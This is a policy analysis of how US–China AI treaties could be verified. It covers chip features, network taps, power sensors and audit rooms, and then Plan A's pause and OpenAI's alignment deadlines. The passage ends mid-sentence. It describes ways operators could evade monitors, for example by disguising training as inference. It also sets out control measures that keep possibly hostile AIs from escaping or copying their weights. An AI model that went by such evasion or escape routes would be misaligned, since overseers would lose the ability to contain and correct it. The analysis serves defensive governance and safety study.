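Leaders might also want answers to unemployment and concentrated power first. Unlike *AI 2040*, the draft names no year for superintelligence, which makes sense if nobody knows how hard alignment is. But it doesn't specify how many years of success would be enough or whose agreement would count as a consensus. Researchers would have to build their record mostly on models no larger than those that existed when the halt began, unless the treaty's technical body made exceptions. And since amendments need consensus on the Executive Council, either the US or China could keep the halt in place after the other was satisfied that it was safe to resume development.

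## Verification technology: the step the treaty plans need first

MIRI's halt could begin without new technology because data centres that inspectors couldn't monitor well enough would have to switch off their chips. David (in Somerville) wrote in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026) that verification tools would let these data centres switch their chips back on. David is a self-described non-expert, but the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, had said much the same in August 2026. Governments need these tools for a halt that leaves existing AI running, and for nearly any milder deal.

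### What there is to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verification problem into declared and undeclared compute. For declared compute, inspectors have to confirm that a country's models and their outputs came from the work it reported, and that the models meet whatever standard the rules set. For undeclared compute, they have to account for everything known data centres did and make sure that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

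Suppose a country declares that it uses 100,000 chips only for inference, which means running models that are already trained. The chips could instead be training a new model. The declaration could also be true of only 60,000 chips while the other 40,000 do something else, or true of all 100,000 while a secret site trains a new model. A check that rules out only one of these possibilities would give a rival country little reassurance.

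The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues for starting with compute partly because frontier AI requires it. A compute figure still won't show whether a model is safe.

Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale use, meaning thousands of chips running for several months. MIRI's treaty is much stricter, since a cluster of that size could break the treaty's training cap within days. A verification system that met Baker and colleagues' goal could therefore miss a serious violation of MIRI's treaty. Such a system would suit an agreement to slow AI development better than one to stop it.

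### Three layers of equipment

Baker and colleagues draw on earlier research and 18 expert interviews to propose six largely independent layers of verification, three that use equipment and three that use people.

Security features inside the chips could reveal the most. Secure boot makes a chip start only with approved software, and confidential computing keeps a workload secret while the chip proves which code it is running. Stronger versions could log a chip's activity for a confidential audit. The main weakness of all these features is that each side has to trust whoever made the chip. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon. Because this adds no parts, the change is almost impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. Engineers still need a way to check that a finished chip matches its published design, and chipmakers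 would then have to adopt open, well-tested security designs. Older chips without these features might need replacing.

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Baker and colleagues would use taps to intercept traffic between chips and compare it with what the operator declared. Engineers could add taps to existing chips, though the strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip. The open research problem is how to prove from the traffic that a cluster did only the declared work. Someone also has to design or find suitable taps and build small computing clusters that both sides can guard, where the traffic would be analyzed.

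Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, puts the taps on the links between the servers and the outside world instead. Those links carry less data, and much of it is readable, such as users' requests and the model's answers. The system would work like this:

1. The tap turns the traffic into hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data, and sends only these to the other country.
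2. The operator keeps the data, or a means of reproducing it exactly.
3. The other country later picks some hashes at random and demands the data behind them.
4. The operator feeds that data into a sealed audit room inside its own facility, where computers belonging to each country rerun the work and compare results.
5. Only the agreed verdict leaves the room.

Random checks work well against anyone who needs to cheat repeatedly. If 1 per cent of the records come from prohibited work, and the auditors can recognise it, 300 checks have only about a 5 per cent chance of finding none of it (0.99 to the power of 300). Deciding how to respond to a mismatch is harder, because it might come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray flipping a bit. If inspectors accept malfunction as an excuse, cheats will use it, and if they treat every fault as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse.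 Cankaya wants both countries to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch, but doesn't specify the procedure.

Analog sensors measure physical effects of computing, such as power use. Inspectors would rerun a sample of the declared work, then check whether all the declared work adds up to the total computing inferred from the sensor readings. An operator might evade this by designing code or data to defeat the reruns, or by tampering with the sensors. Remaining research includes detecting these evasions, predicting how much power a given workload should draw, and building tamper-proof enclosures for servers.

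In August, IFP called it an open question whether power readings would still work if an operator disguised training as inference. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) gave an encouraging but partial answer in November. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of a GPU's activity with a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses the current in a wire, and fitted a statistical model only to idling and inference so that it could flag anything else. The model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five different ways. In a separate test of continuous monitoring, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training between bursts of declared inference. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

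Someone has to guard the recording of normal work, however. If the operator secretly runs training while inspectors make the recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and later miss it, with no sign that the monitor has failed. False alarms could also be a problem. One every 8.8 hours for each GPU would mean more than 1,100 an hour across 10,000 GPUs. That estimate rests on a single alarm, though, which is far too few to establish the true rate. Inspectors could also ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run would set off many monitors at once.

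### Three layers of people

Whistleblower programmes could collect what staff know about violations at declared or hidden sites. They have precedents and need no new technology. But they may fail if a government needs only a few accomplices and picks loyal ones. They also have to protect whistleblowers from a state that wants to silence them.

Inspectors would interview employees and look for inconsistencies between their accounts. This method also has precedents, but its success depends on how well accomplices can lie. Better lie detectors might help, but governments could abuse them.

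National intelligence agencies can use informants, intercepted communications and hacking without the other country's permission. That makes their work more adversarial, and third countries can't easily check what they find. Baker and colleagues list no research problems for these three layers, partly because their work was unclassified, so it's harder to tell how much remains to be done.

People and intelligence matter most for undeclared compute, since taps and sensors can't find a hidden data centre. But an intelligence agency may notice a large building and its power supply without learning what the chips inside are computing. IFP wants US agencies to track foreign chips much as they track nuclear material. Plan A, the deal with China in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, depends heavily on a separate estimate of how much a covert project could still hide.

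Baker and colleagues think the layers that rely on people could give some assurance with little preparation. They expect determined states to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

### Which agreements countries could verify now

In July 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published a broader assessment, *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues. It rated examples of five families of agreement, first with today's means and then after "five years of serious effort".

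| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | The same |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
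| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Harack and colleagues correctly say that countries could verify many AI agreements today, but the agreements in the table that they can already verify are about sharing. ControlAI's and MIRI's treaties restrict what people may do with computers, and countries can't currently verify that kind of agreement unless the computers are switched off.

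Regulating data centres without turning them off would need new infrastructure. One scheme from Harack and colleagues would put simple, single-purpose verification devices inside the data centres and use a separate data centre that both sides have checked to run audits without exposing secrets. They think this could work "within a few years".

They deliberately made four pessimistic assumptions: developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, algorithms may improve quickly, armies and spies will use AI for secret work, and treaties may have to cover even that work. A scheme that works under all four will probably work under milder conditions too.

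The five-year timetable assumes, more optimistically, that somebody makes a serious effort. More than a year later, IFP reported that barely 50 people in the world were working on technical verification, and called even that count optimistic, so the five years had probably not begun.

### How long each stage takes

The shortest well-known estimate comes from AI Futures Project's *Plan A*. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes its supplement on verification and says the monitoring technology "would take 1-2 years to have ready". Other published figures range from weeks to five years, but they measure different things.

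| Source | What would be ready | Lead time | What the figure is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harack and colleagues | Checks on computation in data centres | "A few years", or five in their ratings | An estimate that assumes serious effort |
| Scher and colleagues | Tamper-resistant monitors inside chips | Two to five years | An estimate of development time |
| Astral Codex Ten | Monitoring technology for Plan A's data centres | One to two years | Alexander's account of the supplement |
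| Cankaya | Add-on equipment for existing data centres | Weeks or months | A target for deployment |
| Cankaya | New AI hardware | Years | The usual lead time for AI hardware |

Suppose an agreement that keeps data centres running has to take effect in January 2030. If the verification technology takes one to two years, work could start as late as January 2028 or 2029. If it takes five, work needed to start by January 2025, six months before Harack and colleagues published. Most of this disagreement would disappear if planners separately estimated the time needed to build a working laboratory prototype, have both rivals certify it, and install it at scale.

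Prototypes are progressing fastest. Kimpson's sensor works in a laboratory, and most of the parts for taps exist. This stage could plausibly take one to two years, especially if AI speeds up the engineering.

Certification is much slower. The US and China would each have to be convinced that the equipment reports accurately and leaks nothing, even if the other country built it. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to make electronic systems that rivals could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Even if a monitor worked perfectly, there would be no accepted way to prove to a hostile government that it contained nothing hidden.

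Cankaya therefore tries to avoid shared chips by having each country rely only on its own processors. Fibre splitters would copy every signal, so that each side could see what the other's device sent and compare it with its own calculation. The two countries would need to inspect only simple optical parts together. A splitter can be as basic as two glass fibres fused side by side, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes the tap side of such a system.

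This is probably the best idea in these plans because it leaves much less to certify. But certification is still slow. Cankaya also notes that securing the supply chain for some of the necessary processors takes years, even when only one country's agencies have to trust them. Certification in weeks or months is plausible only if both countries have done that work beforehand.

Cankaya wants the verification equipment to add less than 10 per cent to the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Plan A for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimate that the initial equipment would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that later equipment would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle at that price, but crews would still need access to every large site in both countries,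 including military ones if the agreement covered them.

### A proposal for someone to own the work

The roadmaps are clearer about what needs to be done than about who should do it. In August 2026 IFP wrote that no organisation had a mandate to make sure verification technology would be ready if governments needed it soon. It proposed an AI Verification Consortium (AIVEC), which industry would lead with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department. The consortium would decide what it should be possible to verify and by when, draw up a technical roadmap, and pay teams to carry it out.

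It would first give researchers hardware to experiment on. One advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack more than $3 million, so many small teams can't afford to run tests. An ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions. AI companies could donate some of the equipment, and teams would be free to tamper with it and break it.

IFP also proposes two kinds of prize. Small ones would reward solutions to well-defined problems, such as working out what a cluster is doing from its power and temperature readings, even when its operator tries to hide it. A larger contest would give selected teams real clusters and have them sign mock agreements. Teams would earn money for cheating without getting caught, or for proving that another team had cheated. IFP admits that no contest would match the efforts of a hostile intelligence service, but the contest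 would expose weak designs much earlier than a real treaty would.

The last stage is a fully verifiable data centre. Taps, sensors and audit rooms that each work when tested alone can still fail together, or slow real workloads so much that no company would accept them. The consortium would build a pilot that ran frontier models at a reasonable cost while US intelligence agencies tried to defeat its safeguards. IFP expects the consortium to need several pilots before one is complete. It lets the consortium set the deadlines, which is sensible because nobody yet knows how long certification takes.

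By late 2026, researchers and companies had built only much smaller systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two pilots then under way, based on the companies' own accounts. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, was building a system on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips that uses taps and reruns a model's work to check it. Lucid Computing was running a test site with racks of H100 servers. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the safeguards, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Anthropic's safety roadmap also includes a prototype for verifying inference.

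Alexander said in July that he had recommended private grants to groups developing the technology, though that doesn't confirm the grants were paid. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended a verification workshop in May, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), so interest is wider than IFP's count of 50 might imply. These projects are doing useful work on prototypes, but the US and China have not both certified the same device in any of them.

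### Why nobody wants to go first

Baker and colleagues argue that states may refuse to negotiate limits until they can verify them, and IFP draws the same lesson from nuclear arms control. But states may also refuse to pay for verification technology until they are negotiating, because the equipment has little use without an agreement. Companies have no obvious reason to fund it either, and IFP says the technology is too far from commercial use for industry to develop it alone.

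The engineers are similarly stuck, because only negotiators can tell them which rule to check. Amodo, for instance, asks governments and companies which claims matter most, since some tools work for only one claim. Cankaya proposes keeping evidence about every piece of work, so that auditors can later test it against whatever rule the negotiators choose. This is reasonable, although it makes the system more ambitious and probably slower to build.

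Funding is the easiest part. Philanthropists could pay for a prototype cluster costing tens of millions of dollars without any treaty, and IFP says they could set up the whole consortium without the government if necessary. Project Vela is a precedent for starting the research early. The US military's research agency began this programme to detect nuclear tests in 1959, four years before the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Talks on a ban had started in 1958, so the research and the negotiations went on at the same time. The treaty left out underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on how to inspect for them.

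Negotiators of an AI treaty could narrow their first agreement in the same way. Plan A would start with an inference-only stage, in which monitored chips could run approved models but not train new ones, and add verified training later. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into that first stage. Verifying training is probably harder, but it would allow some training to continue, and governments may not accept a deal that bans it entirely.

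Another approach is to use verification domestically. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute between research, safety work and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat, but argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

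That might be good enough to show that a company had moved most of its chips away from research, but useless for enforcing MIRI's cap. If the error is a share of total compute, a company with the equivalent of a million H100s could hide 60,000 of them, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in about five hours. Foreign inspectors also can't rely on courts and subpoenas as domestic auditors can. Company disclosures would give engineers practice and customers, but they wouldn't settle whether a rival state would trust the equipment.

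Certification by both rivals is the weakest step in this sequence, and the proposed consortium can't complete it alone because the two countries have to do some of the work together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls for research on verification that both countries can trust. IFP suggests that American and Chinese officials use their new AI dialogue to discuss which technologies each would accept. It also recognises that US government involvement might make other countries trust the consortium's equipment less, but thinks speed matters more. That trade is questionable, because if Chinese experts first see a finished American system at the negotiating table, they may have to repeat much of the work before they can accept it, and the time saved on the prototype could be lost in certification.

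The official talks have started, though on other subjects. In September the two governments agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, with the next exchange due by November (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Late that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither government has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen (2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Harack and colleagues had rated rules for AI-enabled weapons as the hardest to verify, even after five years of effort.

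## Plan A: working back from superintelligence in 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* depends on talks like these going much further within about three years. In its main scenario, Plan A, the two countries make their deal in 2029 and open their AI data centres to each other's auditors. The AI Futures Project says superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. Plan A would let AI keep improving under a limit that both governments raise together, whereas ControlAI and MIRI want to stop development at a fixed limit.

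Plan A makes one large optimistic assumption about America. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten that America makes only good choices in the scenario, while other countries behave as they naturally would and try to thwart America when they have a reason to. The scenario therefore has to explain why China would agree to the deal, but it can simply assume that Washington would want it.

### From 2040 back to 2029

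The plan's most important goal for about 2040 is AI that governments can trust, rather than superintelligence. In the scenario, governments then give aligned AIs the final say over what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer", which includes nuclear weapons, while people continue to run everyday policy. After that, waiting to build superintelligence is much less dangerous, because the AIs can stop people from breaking the deal or starting a war. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards mainly for the sake of the story. Alexander thinks that if the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure it was safe, people should give them that time.

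Someone has to solve alignment before the handover. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, doubts that human researchers could do this in a decade. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he says it seems plausible that a billion trustworthy AIs, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could do it in a few years. The plan therefore pauses development in the mid-2030s, at a level where AIs can do the research but can't yet escape. The authors call this level "top-expert-dominating AI", roughly the ability of the best human experts at lower cost and higher speed.

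The safety of the pause depends on control, meaning containment that should work even if the AIs are hostile. Operators would keep the AIs in guarded data centres with outside connections so slow that copying a model's weights over them would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch everything they did and report anything suspicious to people. Researchers would first use this setup to make the AIs honest and cooperative. They would then have vast numbers of them work on alignment, hoping to build a new kind of system whose safety they could prove.

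To reach that level safely, companies have to train their models in monitored data centres from the early 2030s, with both governments raising the capability limit at the same rate. The infrastructure for this has to exist in 2030, and the deal has to come first, in 2029. If the monitoring technology takes one to two years to develop, as Alexander reports, engineers have to start on it by about 2028, before the deal is signed.

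The early dates leave almost no room for delay. In the scenario, superintelligence is only about a year away when the deal is made, and Plan A, by its own account, succeeds "only in the nick of time". Kokotajlo's own median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, so he thinks there is about an even chance that the rapid self-improvement the deal would ban will be possible before the deal exists.

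The later dates are less firm. Alexander writes that the pause would last about ten years, until around 2045, but the scenario's dates leave only about five years for it. Plan A also allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment is still unsolved in 2040. The year 2040 is therefore an estimate of when the work might finish, and the real deadline depends on how long the deal can last.

### Four principles, one of which repairs the others

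Kokotajlo sums up the plan in four principles:

1. **Buy time.** Governments prohibit a rapid "intelligence explosion", in which AIs doing AI research improve themselves faster and faster.
2. **Total research transparency.** Companies publish what they do in their research data centres, including their training methods and alignment techniques. Data centres that serve customers stay private.
3. **Diffuse AI broadly.** Several companies in several countries reach similar capabilities, so that no single project gets an overwhelming lead.
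4. **Make progress reversible.** If the deal breaks down, the rivals destroy the computing power they have added since it began.

He expects the first two to bring about the third. The fourth deals with a problem that the other three create. The world's stock of chips would keep growing during the slowdown, so if the deal collapsed, countries would resume the race with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much compute as before. To prevent this, each country could give its rival a kill switch for its new data centres, or build them abroad. The US might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without bloodshed and, the authors hope, without starting a world war. They call this "mutually assured compute destruction". Plan A makes the threat of sabotage part of the agreement, whereas Barnett and Scher treat it as an alternative to one.

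The repair is only partial, because nobody can unpublish research. One reader replying to the AI Futures Project pointed out that one or two companies might have been close to superintelligence before the deal, but dozens could be close after the deal collapsed. Kokotajlo partly concedes this when he says that "maybe not all" of the progress would be reversible.

Destroying compute would also become extremely costly. In the scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by 2036–37, and the government supports people with a dividend pegged to compute. Destroying the new data centres would take away much of that income. The threat to do so is therefore a strong deterrent against an open bid for superintelligence, but it is hardly believable as a response to anything less.

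### Why the slowdown has a time limit

Alexander gives three main reasons why countries can't simply wait until everyone feels ready.

The first reason is that agreements decay. START and its successor, New START, lasted about three decades, but tensions over Ukraine led to a suspension in 2023, and New START expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The second reason is that a government could hide some of its chips and slowly develop a dangerous AI, which the AI Futures Project calculates would take somewhat more than a decade. The third is that training gets cheaper. Once a university's hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, inspectors can't find everyone who might be doing it. Alexander expects this to become a serious problem within a few decades.

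The earliest of the three sets the limit, so he arrives at "a decade or two". Counted from 2029, that is between 2039 and 2049, which makes 2040 a sensible date near the early end. He adds that a long delay would leave the world exposed to other dangers that AI might reduce, such as engineered pandemics, but he thinks this exposure would allow slightly more time than the other three.

Past treaties have lasted for such different periods that they support almost any estimate of how long an AI deal would last. If it lasted only as long as the Iran nuclear deal, it would end in about 2031, years before the pause. A deal that lasted as long as the START treaties would leave plenty of time.

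The other two limits both depend heavily on how quickly algorithms improve. In the launch discussion, the authors put their scenario's covert project at about 500,000 H100 equivalents. They assumed about 200 million in the whole world at the start of 2029, with roughly half used for AI research. The covert project would therefore have 200 times less compute than all open research combined. Better algorithms could make up for this, and they could also shrink a training run from 100,000 chips to the 100 that a university might own, a thousandfold reduction. A rough calculation gives the time each would take:

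| Yearly gain from better algorithms | Time to make up a 200-fold disadvantage | Time for a thousandfold reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times (the rate Scher and colleagues used) | 5 years | 6 years |
| 1.7 times (about half that speed) | 10 years | 13 years |
| 1.3 times | 20 years | 26 years |

Plan A needs about 11 years, from 2029 to 2040. At the fastest rate, the covert project could do as much by 2034 as all the world's open AI research could have done in 2029. Only the slowest rate leaves Plan A a comfortable margin. The table exaggerates the gap in one way, because no single company would have all 100 million research chips. It may also overstate the covert project's progress, since many improvements work only on large clusters (about 90 per cent of them, by one reader's estimate).

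This is why the authors want AI to progress mostly through more chips, which inspectors can count, and only slowly through better algorithms. They think transparency will help, because companies have less reason to pay for research that their rivals can copy. But publication also makes it easier to hire researchers, who like to publish, and lets the covert project use every new idea. A participant in the launch discussion said that Romeo Dean, another of the authors, has since accepted that regulation has to do the "load-bearing part" of slowing algorithmic progress.

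Another participant imagined how that regulation might work in practice. An Indian company publishes a paper on making its model more pleasant to use. Academics suspect that the model has also become smarter, but the paper is too vague for them to reproduce the method. The American regulator has 200 staff, who are also dealing with biased models and an ocean data centre that is harming fish. By the time it makes progress with its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and America have probably copied the method, and nobody wants to risk a diplomatic crisis over what looks like a small improvement to a chatbot.

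This objection is persuasive because it holds even if nobody breaks the deal on purpose. The participant doubted that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. At that rate, shown in the middle row of the table, Plan A has no time to spare.

### How many chips could stay hidden

The published figures for hidden chips look inconsistent at first. Alexander reports an estimate that governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and Rodriguez and Cox write that about 99 per cent of the relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. But the covert project in Plan A has only 0.25 per cent of the world total.

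| Group of chips | H100 equivalents | Share of world total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All AI chips at the start of 2029 | 200 million | 100% |
| Chips that investigators can't locate | 3 million | 1.5% |
| Chips outside large, declarable data centres | 2 million | 1% |
| The scenario's covert project | 500,000 | 0.25% |

The 99 per cent and 98.5 per cent figures can both be right, because the first describes where the chips are and the second describes how many of them investigators could account for. Investigators may still trace a chip outside the large data centres, such as one in a university laboratory, through sales records, while a government might conceal a large site.

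The covert project is smaller than either remainder because no single government would hold all the missing chips. Alexander also applies the 98.5 per cent to China's chips alone. The 500,000 chips would be 1.5 per cent of about 33 million, so his figure and the authors' agree if China has around a sixth of the world's compute. That seems a reasonable assumption, but if one government could hide all three million chips, its disadvantage would be about 33-fold instead of 200-fold. At half the usual pace of algorithmic progress, it could overcome that disadvantage in six or seven years.

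Alexander expects investigators to trace the chips outside giant data centres largely through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Those records are least reliable for smuggled chips. Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026) identified three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* reports analysts' claims that up to 1.5 million of these chips have reached China. That many chips would have three times the computing power of the scenario's covert project, even if each were only as powerful as an H100.

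However, smuggled chips aren't necessarily hidden from the Chinese government. Many may be running in ordinary commercial data centres that China would have to declare under the deal. Kondi's work is mildly encouraging for the plan because it relied on government records and on trade and corporate data rather than secret intelligence. Still, the smuggling makes it hard to treat 500,000 as an upper limit.

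One reader of the scenario was baffled that the covert project took so long. The reader understood one branch of the story to mean that a Chinese project would reach top-expert AI in about 2043 and superintelligence in 2044, although the open projects had been only a year from superintelligence when they stopped. The authors replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the covert project would have very little of it. If the reader's dates are right, the open world would reach superintelligence about four years before the covert project.

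The authors also expect better lie detectors and monitoring to make governments very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. Even without such tools, they think a project of that size would very probably be found, though they are less sure. Wear and tear should help too. Another reader noted that AI chips may mostly fail after about five years of use. A project that hid its chips in 2029 would then need replacements well before 2040, and new chips are the easiest to track.

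Plan A can withstand far more cheating than MIRI's treaty could. A project with 500,000 H100s could reach MIRI's training cap in about 35 minutes. Under Plan A, the same project would still be well behind the monitored companies, which keep getting more chips.

A reader proposed destroying the chip factories and the machines that supply them. The reader thought that rebuilding the industry and training cutting-edge AIs again would take 10 to 20 years, so a broken deal would be much less dangerous. An author used this argument in reply, saying that the proposal was "plausibly as good or better than Plan A", but that in a world without advanced chips, even 100,000 hidden ones might give a country a real advantage. Monitored scaling is therefore helpful rather than required, by the strict test of whether people could reach the same end state another way.

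### Whether the pause would hold

Another reader doubted that people would still have a choice about handing over power after living for years with millions of human-level AIs. The authors' side replied that governments could adjust the plan. They could pause at a lower level if control didn't work at the level of top experts, and extend the pause if alignment took more than a couple of years.

Each adjustment is reasonable alone, but both use up time. Less capable AIs would help less with alignment research, so it would take longer. A longer pause gives the deal more time to weaken and the covert project more time to catch up. The answer works only if governments have kept several years in reserve.

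People who don't expect superintelligence soon reject the plan because they think governments would make large sacrifices to slow AI progress that is already slow. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls this the strongest and loudest objection, and in some ways the best. Alexander accepts that if AI brings only a few impressive innovations in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and the plan doesn't much matter.

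### Disputes and surveillance

Critics also object that the deal has no procedure for settling disputes short of destroying compute. The story about the Indian company shows why it needs one. Most disagreements would be about whether a paper was detailed enough or a model was slightly too capable, and no sensible leader would blow up a data centre over either. If destruction were the only penalty, small violations would go unpunished until they added up to a large one. One reader thought the scenario relied too much on the American president and Xi settling capability limits by telephone.

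Kokotajlo compares the deal to the coordination between the US and the Soviet Union during the Second World War, when the two governments were constantly in touch although they didn't trust each other. Under Plan A, he expects hundreds of officials on each side to be calling one another all the time. That would help with misunderstandings, but much less if one side thought it would gain from a violation, because the wartime allies had a common enemy in Germany, and the governments in Plan A may not both see AI as one.

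Monitoring could also turn into surveillance. In the scenario, governments monitor data centres and also confine AI-driven economic growth to special zones that all parties watch closely, to prevent an arms race and the misuse of new technology. Alexander acknowledges that stopping technical progress entirely might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions", and says the plan avoids them by finishing before they are necessary. If alignment takes longer than expected, governments would face growing pressure to adopt them.

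Plan A's main protection is to make research public while keeping customers' conversations private. Its authors also resisted a reader's proposal to forbid researchers from sharing ideas, partly because restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI was. Separating public research from private use is sensible, but inspectors would have trouble maintaining the separation because a company could disguise AI research as a customer's work. Auditors would have to look more closely at private use to rule that out, or accept that they would miss some research.

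### Why either government would sign

Plan A argues that China would agree because it shares many of America's worries and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. One reader objected that this treats China as a single person. Xi and the people around him would decide, and a deal that made ordinary citizens much richer might leave those leaders with less power over them. The reply was that losing the race to the US would be worse for the leaders, who could lose power altogether or even be killed.

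That reply depends on Chinese leaders believing that superintelligence is close, but it includes the concession that they seem to regard AI as the US government does, as only an important economic and military technology. A government with that view could reasonably decide that it was a little behind in an ordinary competition and didn't need a deal.

Even if both governments took the danger seriously, they would still have to agree on who gains from the deal. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that being able to verify an agreement doesn't settle this. Plan A would give China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the terms Washington is most likely to reject. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. The two governments would also have to decide who sets the capability limits and who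 inspects sites linked to the military.

Kokotajlo argues that the US might give up its lead because AI is dangerous to whoever has it. He thinks superintelligence could turn on the country that has it or help a president become a dictator, while nuclear weapons pose little risk of either. This is the best answer to Friedman, because it gives American politicians a reason to accept limits that doesn't depend on trusting China. They would have to believe it, though, and the scenario assumes from the start that they are wise enough to do so.

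A reader of the launch post argued that most politicians see AI and China as separate issues, and that a president facing public anger at AI companies could instead take them over using the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government wide powers over industry. The reader also doubted that a government worried enough to negotiate with China would leave superintelligence in private hands. If that's right, Plan A's many competing companies might not survive the politics needed to get the deal signed.

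According to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), the leaders of the two countries agreed to launch an official AI dialogue in May 2026. Such a dialogue is a long way from letting a rival's auditors into every large data centre, and the scenario allows only about three years to get there.

The authors put the probability of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20 per cent. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". Together, these estimates imply about a 4 to 17 per cent chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe. They also make the plan much more likely to fail because no deal is reached than because catastrophe follows one. The 5 to 20 per cent range is less settled than it looks, since Kokotajlo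 has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan, according to the legal affairs site Lawfare.

### Regulating at home first

By late July 2026, less than three weeks after the launch, Kokotajlo had changed his mind about the order of the steps. He told 80,000 Hours that the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argued that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing the US would slow China too.

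In the new order, the plan no longer starts with its most difficult dependency. In the original chain, American companies can't slow down until China has agreed, and neither side can rely on the agreement until it can check the other's chips. If the US starts alone, it needs only its own laws, auditors and courts, and the equipment that a rival government would trust can come later. Kokotajlo's near-term suggestions include tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and limiting how companies use their compute, for instance by reserving 80 per cent for customers and 20 per cent for research. Since the authors assume that about half of all AI compute will go to research in 2029, such a rule would cut research compute by 60 per cent. Companies could soon make up the loss by buying more chips, so the government would have to keep lowering the research share.

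The time this would gain depends on how closely China follows the US. Scher and colleagues expected a pause by the US alone to gain only about six months. Kokotajlo's argument suggests that a Chinese company that caught up would then slow down too, because it would have nobody left to copy. That is plausible, but a Chinese company would be leading for the first time, and China's government might be less willing to stop while ahead than to match an American limit while still behind.

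An American slowdown would also weaken China's main reason to sign, which is that it is losing. The US could keep some pressure on by threatening to lift its limits if China refused to match them, as Aguirre proposes for his pause. Research transparency would have to wait until China signed in any case, because requiring American companies to publish their methods earlier would give China one of the deal's main benefits without any commitment in return.

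## OpenAI's deadlines for solving alignment and automating research

Plan A relies on large numbers of AIs to solve alignment during a pause in the mid-2030s. OpenAI announced much the same research strategy in July 2023, but without the pause. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, by mid-2027, and promised the effort a fifth of the compute it had secured so far. It closed the team doing this work after ten months. In October 2025, OpenAI set two more dated goals, this time for its AI's capabilities. It aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026, which it says it has achieved, and an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

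### Working back from mid-2027

OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly by having people rate its answers and then making highly rated answers more likely. The company did not expect this to work for superintelligence, because people can't reliably judge the work of a system much smarter than they are. So it planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, run it on vast amounts of compute, and have it work out how to align more capable systems.

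The team first had to make that researcher trustworthy, which required several kinds of research:

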